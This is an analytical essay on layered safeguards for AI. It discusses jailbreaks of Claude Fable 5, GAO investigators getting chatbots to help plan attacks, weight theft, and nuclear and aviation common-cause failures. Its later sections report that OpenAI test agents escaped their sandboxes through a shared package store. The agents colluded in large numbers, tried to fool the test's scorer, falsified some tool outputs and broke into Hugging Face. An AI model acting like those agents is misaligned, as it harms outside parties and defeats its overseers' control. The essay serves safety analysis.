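A rough calculation shows how quickly this kind of protection can disappear. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and a failure at any of them ends it:

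| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement at each step almost quadruples the chance of success. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, so these figures don't model The Last Ones. But they suggest why a long attack can go from rarely succeeding to routinely succeeding between two versions of an AI model.

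Tedium also protected companies that weren't worth the trouble. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder network cost $168. At that price, an attacker with $16,800 could start runs against a hundred companies on the same evening and leave the tedious work to the model. Small firms that relied on tedium for protection would then need another safeguard.

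Fixed delays still have value, because a more capable model can't shorten a five-minute lockout or the fifteen-minute hold on uploads in the customer-records example unless it can change the setting. But it needs less time to work out how to carry out the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have been long enough for an alert security team to intervene. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget. At that speed, a break-in that began at 8 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 1:20 a.m., when many companies have nobody at work.

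According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days, monitor continuously, and be able to isolate a compromised system while critical services keep running. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. An organisation that used to have a week to respond could follow the advice slowly without suffering for it.

### One strong safeguard or many weak ones

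This supports an objection to layering itself. A capable enough attacker can get past any safeguard below a certain strength. Against an intelligence agency that knows flaws nobody else has found, a company gains little from adding ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs, because the agency gets past the fifth as easily as the first. The company would do better to spend its whole budget on one safeguard the agency can't beat. A single safeguard is also easier to check, because every extra one interacts with the others and may have flaws of its own. For example, a filter that reads every conversation gives attackers another place to steal conversations from.

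Zero Energy fits this objection well. Its many controls stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every attempt but stopped the two newer models in none of their completed runs. If each control had had an independent chance of stopping an attack, the stronger models would probably have failed at least some of the time. The pattern looks more like a capability threshold that the newer generation of models had passed and the older one had not. However, three models on one network are weak evidence, and a staffed network might have given a different result.

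The usual reply is that having several layers doesn't justify making them weak. Safety engineers begin with the best barrier they can build and add another because even an excellent barrier sometimes fails. The strong safeguard may also have a flaw unknown to its designers, and if it stands alone, anyone who finds the flaw gets past the whole defence. On this view, a defender should want several strong safeguards and need not choose between one strong safeguard and many weak ones.

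Safeguards cost money, so a developer may have to choose between several weak ones and one strong one. Suppose the same budget buys either three safeguards that each take an attacker 100 tries to get past, or one that takes 10,000. If the attacker gets no feedback, getting past all three takes a million tries, so they are the better purchase. But if he learns which safeguard blocked him, they take only 300 tries, and the single safeguard is better. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the attacker can tell which safeguard blocked him. A developer can check this, and can often prevent it by giving the same uninformative reply to every blocked request.

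Suppose each safeguard also has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that lets an attacker straight through. Relying on the single strong safeguard then means a 5% chance of losing everything. Without flaws, two safeguards that each take 5,000 tries would still take an adaptive attacker 10,000 in total. If their flaws are independent, both would have one only 0.25% of the time. Splitting the money between two safeguards therefore looks like an obvious improvement.

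But this works only if half the money buys half the strength. Sometimes it buys nothing, as when a company can afford to rewrite only half of a vulnerable program and the attacker uses the other half. At other times the first half of the money buys nearly all the strength, and spending the rest on the same safeguard adds little. A defender would need to know how much strength each safeguard gains with spending against the attackers they expect, and few AI developers know this.

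The restrictions inside an AI model can't yet serve as one strong safeguard. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The closest substitute is usually to remove what the attacker would use. The NCSC tells organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet. Removing the customer-records agent's upload feature works the same way, because an attacker then can't use it to get a file out, however many times they try.

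## Bypasses that left other safeguards in place

A company can remove a file-upload feature and still have a useful support agent. It can't do the same with an AI model that people use to find flaws in software, because attackers want the same ability that customers pay for. The developer has to restrict that ability with safeguards, and people will sometimes get past one of them. If no harm follows, there are three possible reasons:

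- another safeguard stopped the attack;
- the bypass gave the attacker little that other tools don't already offer;
- nobody with bad intent used it.

The argument for layered protection gains support only if another safeguard stopped the attack. Suppose someone picks an office lock and nothing goes missing. If the guard caught a burglar, the owner has learned that the guard works. If the burglar found only free leaflets, or the person was a locksmith testing the door, the owner has learned nothing about the guard. (A lack of malicious users is thin protection anyway, since AI agents can do damage that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.)

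### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and the company also analyses past use for patterns of misuse. During a conversation, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. When they block a cybersecurity request, it goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

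Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions on several sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had overcome only the model's trained refusals, and that the classifiers, which run separately from the model, still worked as designed. But Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The classifiers may therefore have had nothing dangerous to block, in which case the episode barely tested them.

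Researchers at Amazon found a different bypass that had much larger consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Tech Policy Press, the information reached US officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On Friday 12 June, after Jassy spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then put both models under export controls covering every destination outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models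 for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

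The two sides disagree about what happened on the Friday. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic said officials had not identified specific concerns, though it understood that they believed they knew of a bypass. Fortune (2026) reports both accounts. A senior official complained that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), while a source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

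Much of this could be true at once. Officials may have demanded a fix without giving Anthropic enough detail to make one, and they may have taken its questions as a refusal. Those involved may also have disagreed about which model had the problem. The official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, while Sacks and Anthropic both referred to Fable 5.

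### Whether the bypass justified withdrawal

The government's case can start from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep that ability from the general public. Within three days of the release, officials learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards, and they couldn't yet know how much more the method would unlock.

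In his letter, which Reuters (2026) saw, Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A government with that fear has a reason to act before it has proof, because it can let a model return after two weeks but can't undo a break-in at a power company. The nuclear rule against running a plant with a safeguard missing is similarly cautious.

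Anthropic's case begins with the claim that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. If one narrow bypass were enough to justify withdrawal, no highly capable model could stay on sale for long, and defenders would lose a tool that they use to find and repair flaws. A developer should therefore expect its classifiers to fail sometimes and have other safeguards ready. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which means looking through past use for signs of misuse. (Offline monitoring also requires data retention, because a company can't examine conversations that it has deleted.)

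Anthropic also argues that the Amazon bypass never reached anything dangerous. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a *safety margin*, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can let through requests in the margin without letting through dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Anthropic considers such bypasses minor and counts the Amazon bypass among them.

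Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, broadly agreed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She had read the report, which Anthropic had shown her.

The margin in the classifiers' coverage is sensible engineering, but it isn't a separate safeguard, just as extra steel in a reactor vessel isn't. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon bypass, it got past the edge of the classifiers' coverage while the rest of that coverage still worked. Even if a method had got past the rest too, safety training, access controls and monitoring would have remained in place.

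There is little evidence on how well the other safeguards would have worked. Safety training didn't stop the Amazon researchers, since the model answered them. Access controls limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but Fable 5 was on general release. *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't mention whether monitoring had detected the researchers' requests, and if monitoring only detects a request afterwards, the account can be closed but the user already has the answer. Anthropic is right that other safeguards have to provide part of the protection, but the episode doesn't show that they could have provided it.

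The government therefore had a fairly strong case for a short pause while experts found out how far the bypass went, but a weaker one for the export controls it chose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, and a bypass works just as well for an American. The controls also took Mythos 5 away from partners who already had it with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers gave those partners nothing new. Officials might reply that the controls were meant to keep the models from reaching foreign intelligence services by any path, but that concern existed before Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

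### When other models can do the same

Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker than Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of those vulnerabilities.

This is a good reason to think that the bypass did little harm. But, as with the burglar who found only free leaflets, it is no evidence that Fable 5's other safeguards would have stopped something worse. The Amazon researchers were also not trying to attack anyone. So of the three reasons for "no harm", the two that don't count in favour of layered protection clearly apply to this episode.

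The comparison is limited because the outputs in Amazon's report are only a sample of what the bypass could produce. Weaker models' success with that sample doesn't show what else Fable 5 might have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-level model, but it doesn't explain how it prompted the weaker models, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find after someone has said which part of a program to look at.

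The new classifier also looks a little odd, because it blocks the reported technique but passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user gets much the same result. The change is useful mainly if the technique could have produced something more serious from Fable 5, which is what worried the government.

Outsiders have had to trust Anthropic for much of this, because it ran the comparison itself. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In the post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording suggests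 officials thought the risks had changed, but Anthropic maintains that the original bypass was minor.

One outside test does support Anthropic on the strength of its classifiers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

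| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so an attacker with a new idea might do better. A narrow bypass like Amazon's wouldn't count as universal, so the result is compatible with both sides' accounts of what happened in June. FAR.AI published it four weeks after Fable 5 returned, and it may reflect the new classifiers more than the ones Amazon's researchers got past.

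The gap between the models also makes Anthropic's comparison less reassuring. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can go to another. A strong safeguard on Fable 5 therefore doesn't protect the public from an attacker who can do the same harm with Grok. If each developer excuses its own bypasses because rival models give the same help, no developer will see a reason to fix them, even if every model has them.

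Luck also played a part in June, because the people who found the bypass worked for a company that reported it. Anthropic can't control who finds the next one first, but it has since tried to make such reports less dependent on luck with a programme on the platform HackerOne, where security researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework

The June dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework for rating bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each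 from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber-attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by skilled people | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
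| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to give an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. A bypass that any novice could look up and use would still rate very low if it gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A developer should still deal with a bypass that scores 0 through its ordinary security practices.

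Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have rated high, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A bypass's rating will therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

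With such a scale, the argument about Fable 5 would have been largely about one number, the capability gain. Anthropic's tests imply a gain of 0 for the outputs in Amazon's report. An official who suspected that the method could elicit more than those outputs would have chosen a higher score. The framework wouldn't have settled who was right, but both sides would have known which experiment to run next.

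The framework mostly rates the bypass and leaves out the safeguards that remain, though some of them affect the scores indirectly. If an output filter still removes the dangerous part of an answer, the attacker gains less, and the score for capability gain should be lower. If only customers with special access can try the method, it is harder to discover. But none of the four scores, as Tom's Hardware describes them, measures whether monitoring would catch the attacker in time or whether the target has its own defences.

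Suppose two companies sell the same model and the same bypass works at both. The first checks its customers' identities and has staff who can stop a suspicious session within a minute, while the second sells to anybody and keeps no logs. The bypass could easily get the same rating at both companies, although it might leave some safeguards in place at the first and none at the second.

There is a decent argument for leaving the other safeguards out of the score. When a report first arrives, nobody has tested whether the monitoring would catch this particular bypass, and a developer eager to keep its product on sale will be tempted to assume it would. Anthropic's draft guards against this by treating the calculated score as a minimum. Staff may raise it, for example if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness, but may not lower it.

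This kind of rating can tell a developer which bypass to fix first. To decide whether a model should stay on sale in the meantime, the developer or a government also has to apply the survival test to the remaining safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's related view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

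### Defences outside the chatbot

For some harms, most of the remaining safeguards lie outside the AI system. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by having investigators pose as ordinary users. It released the results on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814. The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

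All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got past the refusals on each one and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans, which GAO judged largely viable after consulting experts.

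The companies' later safeguards did little in time. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that two others removed parts of the chat histories, and that GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. If the harm is that a user obtains a plan, the protection on all four chatbots failed completely.

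If the harm is the attack itself, more safeguards stand in the way. An attacker still has to buy materials without making a seller suspicious, avoid the police and get past security at the site. GAO's Kevin Walsh says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the AI can't go to the store for you. Even a late suspension could help, because preparing an attack takes time, and a company that reported the user promptly might give the police a chance to act.

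GAO said an attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied, and it didn't test those circumstances. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that the result's importance depends on the other defences and that most of them are unfinished. It also mentions reports that both chatbots in the bombing scenario suggested ways to avoid law enforcement. A chatbot that has lost its restrictions can advise an attacker on how to get past the outside defences, so those defences are less independent than they look.

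One answer proposed a date that didn't match any scheduled event, and others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Mistakes like these might spoil a real attack, but only by luck, and a better model would make fewer of them.

No harm followed from the test because the people running it were investigators. It is still unclear whether the chatbots gave them much more than a web search would have. Anthropic raised this question, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the companies.

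OpenAI replied that it had since rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives. That is encouraging, but investigators had written those requests for an older model. An adaptive attacker would have reworded them after the first refusal, as the investigators presumably did. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) also cited monitoring, human review and enforcement. OpenAI is right to cite these safeguards, since they could still work after a refusal fails, but GAO's test gives little sign that they work quickly enough.

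In the AI Security Institute's 122 runs of July 2026, a human maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a software project, rejected malicious code. This supports the argument because a separate safeguard blocked the harmful step itself. A maintainer who reads the code also has better evidence than an approver who sees only an AI's summary of it. The rejection is more reassuring if the project's rules require a maintainer to read all code before it is added. If the maintainer just happened to look at that change, the next one might get through.

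## Single events that removed several safeguards

The maintainer could reject the malicious code because whatever had gone wrong in the AI's work did not affect the maintainer's judgement. Engineers sometimes think they have made their safeguards independent in this way when they haven't, and may find out only when one event removes several at once.

### Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down because its fuel keeps giving off heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast had six reactors and three sources of power: the grid, thirteen emergency diesel generators, and batteries for the instruments and some of the controls.

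On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The generators started automatically and cooling continued, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The loss was still partial at this point, because the backup was working. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all the generators and the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. Some batteries failed because of the flood, and others ran down. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

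The standard two separate power supplies are the off-site grid and on-site generators. A single undersea earthquake disabled both when the shaking cut off grid power and the resulting tsunami knocked out the generators.

One generator, at Unit 6, kept working. To deliver power, a generator needs a way to get rid of its own heat and working switchgear, the panels that pass its current on to the pumps. The flood tested these needs almost separately:

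| Generators | Cooling | Switchgear | After the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, spread over all six units | Seawater, from pumps on the shore | Mostly in basements | None worked |
| One each at Units 2 and 4 | Air | In a flooded basement | Dry, but unable to deliver power |
| One at Unit 6 | Air | Dry | Worked |

Unit 6 also had two water-cooled generators. They stayed dry but couldn't run because the flood had disabled their seawater pumps, so the type of cooling determined which of Unit 6's generators could run. At Units 2 and 4, the air-cooled generators stood above the water on the ground floor of a separate building, but the flood reached the switchgear below them. TEPCO therefore gained nothing that day from having given those two units a different kind of generator.

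Height also mattered. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the water there reached 14 or 15 metres. Units 5 and 6 stood about 3 metres higher. The plant's designers had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. The shoreline pumps, the basements and the switchgear all relied on that estimate, so the error left all of them exposed. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* describes extensive damage to the seawater pumps and a heavy oil tank that floated away. The beta-factor model represents this type of shared cause, and another generator in the same basement would have flooded with the rest.

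Unit 5 lost all its own generators, but workers connected it to the surviving generator at Unit 6, and both reactors reached a safe, cold state on 20 March. The generator kept the reactors safe long enough for workers to install replacement seawater pumps and restore the other things the reactors needed, but it was not a sufficient safeguard by itself. The crew also had more time because operators had shut both reactors down for inspection before the earthquake, so the fuel was giving off much less heat than at Units 1 to 3.

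### United Airlines Flight 232

One event can disable several safeguards that are in the same place, even if they share no equipment. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst during a flight from Denver to Chicago. A DC-10's pilots use hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the aircraft had three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid and pumps. A leak or a broken pump in one would have left the other two working.

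All three hydraulic systems had to reach the control surfaces in the tail, so their lines ran close together near the engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that fragments of the engine's fan had cut the lines of two systems and that the engine's failure had disabled the third. The fluid drained and none of the controls responded. The crew had no procedure to follow, because the industry had considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need one.

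The pilots still had the two engines on the wings. They could turn the aircraft roughly by giving one engine more power than the other, and make it climb or descend by changing the power of both. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. More than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived. Engine thrust was a weak substitute for the controls, and nobody had counted it as a safeguard, but it didn't depend on the hydraulic lines.

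A fourth hydraulic system might well have made no difference. Four years earlier, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its systems when a pressure wall near the tail gave way.

For the hydraulic lines to be independent against a bursting engine, they would need to be too far apart for one spray of fragments to reach them all, or have something solid between them. Either is hard in a tail, because the lines all run to the same place. Engineers later added a valve to the DC-10 instead. It closes off part of one system if that system starts losing fluid in the tail, which saves the remaining fluid for controls farther forward. The pilots would still lose a good deal of control, but not all of it.

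How far apart safeguards need to be depends on the event. Two metres and a steel plate might protect a hydraulic line from a fragment. At Fukushima the flood covered most of the site, so moving a generator to the building next door did not help unless its switchgear was also out of the water.

### When somebody else has the model

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, stored in files. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computing power can run the model. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, most of the safeguards described so far no longer apply to those copies, because those safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model.

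| Control dimension | What happens to it on a copy held by someone else |
|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | Comes with the copy, but the holder can train it away |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Gone |
| Access and identity | Gone, since the holder needs no account |
| Permissions and isolation | The holder chooses them |
| Monitoring and response | Gone |
| Controls outside the AI system | Still in place |

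A single theft of the weights removes four of the six dimensions and lets the thief remove a fifth. The developer can't recall a stolen copy. Theft is in one way worse than publication, because it may go unnoticed for months. A developer who publishes weights knows it has done so and can test the model first.

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse logs of the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, where no provider's filter applied. An attacker could avoid providers' filters in the same way.

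Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training is a safeguard that is harder to get around. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject, much more than refusal training usually withstands. But the models could still use the information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, so the safeguard hinders a thief less if he already has the right documents. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant, while much of the skill of attacking software is ordinary programming skill.

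The outside controls also vary with the harm. Suppliers can refuse to sell materials to somebody making a biological weapon, although Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work. Breaking into a company requires no materials, so only the company's own defences remain.

Because so little survives the theft of a model's weights, it makes sense to spend heavily on preventing it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* mentions that the research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for this purpose. A simple measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the files come to one terabyte and the outgoing link carries at most 10 megabits a second, copying them takes more than nine days, which gives monitoring a fair chance of detecting the theft. The limit has to cover every link, including any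 that an attacker sets up. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack, and of others in its family, into restricted storage. It also removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

### The July 2026 incident: what OpenAI had switched off

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do at their most capable, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) names three:

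- classifiers, which block dangerous cybersecurity requests;
- system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds;
- auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead.

One decision removed all three safeguards. There was a decent reason for it, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. But the nuclear rule about running a plant without one of its safeguards applies here. With all three off, safety depended on isolation, the models' own training, and somebody noticing trouble and stopping it.

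OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet, and didn't intend the agents to have any contact with one another. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use Artifactory, a software package store that it hosted itself. Many of them had used the same credential for it. Agents could leave information in Artifactory for others to find, and it had connections that the sandboxes lacked. The agents' isolation from the internet and their isolation from one another therefore depended on the same service. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

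Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reviewed what the agents did next (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

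The agents did not act as a check on one another, even though there were so many of them. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Many also had the same reason to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and according to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

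### Who noticed, and when

The monitoring detected warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
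| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's own systems flagged the intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and published a notice |
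| 19 July | An OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's alert came on the 19th, six days after the intrusion had ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face's detection was therefore the first safeguard to reveal the intrusion, though it did not prevent it. Because Hugging Face is a different company, with different staff and tools, nothing that failed at OpenAI could disable its detection. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend timing helped the attack.

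The 27 June alert may be the most instructive case. The tool worked, and the responders found the right cause and even noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The safeguard failed because the test was allowed to continue. In the 5 July repair, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the paths the agents had used, but all the agents could still reach the rebuilt Artifactory. They were on the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment.

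OpenAI argues that the missing safeguards would have helped. In its early experiments, its products' standard instructions and software cut models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it tested, and the monitoring OpenAI has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced these figures itself, after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the safeguards. Even so, if a hundredfold cut had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, only seven would have remained, with far less help from one another.

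The three investigators had six days and an enormous number of records, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies from the agents but said that they couldn't rule them out. The records also included falsified tool outputs, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but an outside reader can't tell whether they do.

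noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also mentions a shared credential at Hugging Face, which gave full control of a group of computers. The agents downloaded private code and read internal data, so protection against disclosure failed completely. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. This may be only weak evidence that its safeguards worked, because the agents were looking for clues about a test and had little reason to tamper with anything public.

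### A bad sandbox, or too much faith in sandboxes

The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, argues that the escape is a distraction. He says many sandboxes are badly built and the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder is a vendor in this field, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the record contains plenty of support for it. OpenAI made mistakes that did not take a brilliant opponent to exploit. It had handed out a shared credential and let a test continue after an alert. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI left a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the machine's operating system when it rebuilt Artifactory.

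He recommends scoring a sandbox on seven layers, such as its network boundary, its handling of credentials and its records of the agent's actions. A score would help buyers compare products, but it could mislead them if they read it as a count of independent safeguards, since in July one service was involved in the failure of several of those layers.

The opposite reading is that a better sandbox would only have postponed OpenAI's problem. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that concentrating on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will still try to get out if their motives haven't changed. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, argues that a sandbox, like any software, has bugs, which the models inside are getting better at finding. Some of the flaws the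 agents used in July were unknown even to Artifactory's makers, so careful patching would not have closed them.

SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* describes coding agents that caused trouble outside their sandboxes because trusted software there acted on their output. On that view, the sandbox boundary has to include everything that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output, which could be a very large number of systems in a large company.

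The first reading explains what happened in July well. OpenAI could have closed the main route by doing without Artifactory, though that would have been less convenient. Removing a route protects against unknown flaws as well as known ones. The second reading is a better guide to what happens next. The September escape through a DNS misconfiguration came after OpenAI had tightened its isolation, and monitoring caught it.

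OpenAI came close to the second view. It concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Cotra wants developers to remove the motive to cheat. That would help, but relying on it alone would create the same problem as relying only on a sandbox, because every copy of a model has the same training and may fail in the same way.

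### What the safeguards had in common

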